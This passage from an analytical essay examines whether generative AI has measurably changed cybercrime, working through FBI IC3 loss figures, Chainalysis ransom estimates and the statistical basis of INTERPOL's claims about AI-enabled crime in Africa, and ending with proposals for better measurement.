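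Beaumont was right about the incidents of 2023 and 2024, but the claim that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing" stopped being true in less than a year. Dupont and colleagues treat the affair as an example of the security industry's habit of selling through fear. That habit has continued since their paper. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026*, for example, called the ransomware of two large gangs, Qilin and Akira, "AI-driven" without giving any evidence.

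### Losses reported to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives yearly totals of the losses that victims reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, covering years before and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The amounts below are not adjusted for inflation, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Year | Reported losses | Change on previous year | Growth |
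|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2bn | | |
| 2021 | $6.9bn | +$2.7bn | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3bn | +$3.4bn | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5bn | +$2.2bn | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6bn | +$4.1bn | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9bn | +$4.3bn | 26% |

The average growth rate over several years is

growth per year = (last ÷ first)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

Recorded losses grew by an average of 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, calculated as (10.3 ÷ 4.2)^(1/2) − 1, and by 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, calculated as (20.9 ÷ 10.3)^(1/3) − 1.

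Recorded losses have doubled since ChatGPT appeared, but their yearly percentage growth has been half what it was from 2020 to 2022. Advocates of either view can therefore cite an accurate figure. In dollars, the yearly increase was slightly larger after 2022 ($3.5 billion against $3.1 billion). The years 2020 to 2022 are an unusual baseline because so much of life moved online during the pandemic. From 2015 to 2020, losses rose from about $1 billion to $4.2 billion, a little over 30% a year. Growth since 2022 has not been faster than that.

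Slower growth in recorded losses doesn't show that AI had no effect. Growth might have slowed more without it, and a given growth rate is harder to sustain as the total gets larger.

The number of complaints rose 27% between 2020 and 2025, from 791,790 to 1,008,597, while the average loss rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. Most of the fivefold rise in total reported losses therefore came from larger losses per complaint. Some of that increase may reflect a change in who files complaints, because reporting is voluntary and a person who has lost a house deposit has more reason to report it than one who has lost $50.

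### Which frauds grew

If agents help most with conversation, frauds that consist of conversation should be growing fastest. The table compares 2025 with 2024. Its last column shows the share of each crime's 2025 losses reported in complaints that mention AI.

| Crime | Complaints | Losses | Average loss in 2025 | AI-labelled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government impersonation | +87% | +97% | $24,600 | 0.9% |
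| Tech support fraud | +33% | +46% | $44,700 | 0.9% |
| Card and cheque fraud | +46% | +41% | $15,100 | 0.6% |
| Romance and similar fraud | +29% | +38% | $40,100 | 2.0% |
| Investment fraud | +52% | +32% | $118,500 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | +16% | +10% | $123,000 | 1.0% |

The pattern fits the prediction loosely. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment, grew least, although AI writes such emails well. Its victims usually pay by bank transfer, which a bank can sometimes stop. In 3,900 cases that the FBI raised with banks in 2025, the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. But card and cheque fraud grew by 41% even though it needs much less conversation, so conversation can't fully explain the pattern.

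Investment fraud complaints rose by half while the average loss fell from $137,000 to $118,500. We would expect this pattern if AI reduced the work of talking to each victim, but one year of data is weak evidence, and the average loss in romance fraud rose by 7%.

How victims pay probably explains more of the growth in losses than AI does. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion in 2025, or 54% of all losses.

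### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints in 2025 as related to AI, or 2.2% of all complaints. They accounted for $893 million in losses, or 4.3% of the total. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI-related losses.

The label means only that the complaint refers to AI. It can overcount, because many investment frauds advertise an AI product. INTERPOL describes African frauds that promoted fake AI trading platforms, and a victim who reported one of those would mention AI even if people had written every message. The label can also undercount, because victims often cannot tell that a machine is writing to them. The FBI thinks that many investment fraud victims do not realise how far AI may have been involved.

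An extreme assumption would be that none of the $893 million labeled as AI-related would have been lost without AI, and that AI caused no losses in 2024. Even then, AI would account for about a fifth of the increase in losses in 2025. Without AI, losses that year would have been $19.98 billion, up 20% on 2024 instead of 26%.

AI-related losses would have to be nearly five times the labelled amount to equal the whole increase of $4.3 billion. That is possible if victims notice AI in only one case out of five, but many of those victims might have lost the money to a human fraudster even without AI. The FBI's three-year comparison tables have no row for AI, so nobody can yet say whether the labelled losses are growing faster than the rest.

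### Ransom payments

The FBI's total for ransomware losses fell from $59.6 million in 2023 to $12.5 million in 2024, then rose to $32.3 million in 2025. These figures are a poor measure of actual losses. The FBI warns that they exclude lost business, wages and repairs, as well as victims who go straight to a field office, and that some victims report no amount. In 2024, the $22 million ransom for Change Healthcare was larger than the FBI's total for the year.

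Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, makes better estimates by adding up the payments that reach addresses it has linked to gangs. It estimates that ransom payments were about $1 billion in 2021, $0.6 billion in 2022, $1.2 billion in 2023, and between $0.8 billion and $0.9 billion in both 2024 and 2025. Its totals for past years rise as it identifies more addresses. Whether payments have risen or fallen depends on the starting year here as well, since the latest totals are higher than in 2022 but lower than in 2021.

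Ransomware complaints to the FBI rose by 28% between 2023 and 2025, while payments fell by roughly a third. Flashpoint's count of victims kept rising in the first half of 2026. By the test suggested earlier, more attacks without more money mean that gangs lack willing payers, not skilled intruders. If that is right, agents will bring many more attacks but much less growth in income. The FBI's AI label is no use for testing this, because only 16 of 3,611 ransomware complaints carried it, and no losses were recorded for those 16.

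### How INTERPOL arrived at 55%

On 3 August 2026, INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". The next day, *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* (Muncaster, 2026) restated this as 55% of all reported digital crime on the continent.

The number comes from a questionnaire that INTERPOL sent to 49 African member countries, 36 of which replied. One question asked how often they saw AI used in cybercrime cases, with the possible answers "frequently", "occasionally", "rarely", "never" and "not sure". INTERPOL added together the 8% who answered "frequently" and the 47% who answered "occasionally".

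With 36 replies, the 8% and 47% match 3 and 17 countries, so the 55% appears to be a share of countries, not of crimes. Mauritius would then count as much as Nigeria. (Twenty of 36 countries is 56%, so somebody seems to have added the rounded figures.)

An invented example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose AI played a part in half of the cases in the 3 "frequently" countries, in 5% of cases in the 17 "occasionally" countries, and in none elsewhere, and that every country had the same number of cases. The share of cases using AI would be

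(3 × 50% + 17 × 5%) ÷ 36 ≈ 6.5%

The real share could be higher or lower, since police in many of these countries would struggle to recognise when AI was used. According to the same survey, only 22% of digital forensic units have a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and 89% of respondents called underreporting a pervasive problem.

### A doubling that came from one case

INTERPOL also announced that cybercrime losses in Africa had more than doubled, from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, driven mainly by AI-facilitated scams and automated deception. Its footnote cites Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025), which credits these figures, and a rise in victims from 35,000 to 87,000, to a World Economic Forum report.

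That report, the World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas Impact Report 2025* (2025), covers a research project that helps police disrupt criminal networks. According to the World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas* page, the project supported two INTERPOL operations in Africa, both called Serengeti. For the first, which ran for two months in autumn 2024, INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) reports more than 35,000 victims and nearly $193 million in losses worldwide. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) reports nearly 88,000 victims for the second, which ran from June to August 2025.

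The figures match too closely for chance, so the "annual losses" are almost certainly the losses that police linked to two operations. They reached INTERPOL's assessment through two other organisations. A rise from one operation to the next reflects how much fraud police uncovered, which depends on where they looked.

Most of the second total also comes from a single case. In Zambia, police broke up an investment scheme with 65,000 victims and estimated losses of $300 million. Without it, the 2025 figures would be about $184 million and 22,000 victims, both lower than in 2024. INTERPOL's account of the scheme mentions heavy advertising and several apps that victims had to download, but not AI.

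INTERPOL's assessment also estimates that cybercrime did at least $5 billion of direct damage in Africa in 2025, ten times the figure in the announcement. The two estimates are too far apart to support a claim about growth in a single year.

### What losses can show about a change of kind

Total losses measure how much money criminals took, so they reflect the speed and volume of crime. They can rise for years without any change in the offence, the way criminals organise or the victims, and they can stay low while the kind of crime is changing. CryptoLocker, for example, took far less than bank thieves did, yet it started a different kind of criminal business.

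Some crimes hardly appear in such totals. In 2025 the FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, the threat to publish someone's intimate images. It recorded about $44 million in losses from them, or 0.2% of the year's total. Faked sexual images are the strongest candidate for a new offence, but most of their victims also lose no money.

The distribution of losses is more revealing than the total. If agents make smaller victims worth attacking, the median loss should fall while the number of victims rises, and small firms should make up a larger share of ransomware victims. The FBI publishes averages, which a few very large cases can pull up, but it could easily add medians by type of crime.

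Researchers need case files to see whether criminals have changed how they organise themselves. Prosecutors and police know roughly how many people took part in a fraud, what each did and what they bought from suppliers. If the average crew behind a million-dollar fraud shrank from ten people to two over several years, that would be far better evidence of transformation than any loss figure. The evidence would arrive late, since cases take years to reach court, and it would cover only the crews that got caught.

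To measure AI's share of crime, investigators could pick 1,000 reported cases at random each year and check them all for the same list of signs, such as logs from an AI company, code left on a server or the timing of replies. If 20% of the cases showed such signs, the margin of error from sampling would be about 2.5 percentage points either way, small enough to detect a real change from year to year. The sample would still miss victims who never report, and only a survey of the general public can find them. The national crime survey for England and Wales already covers fraud, and could add a question about whether the victim ever spoke to the fraudster, and for how long.
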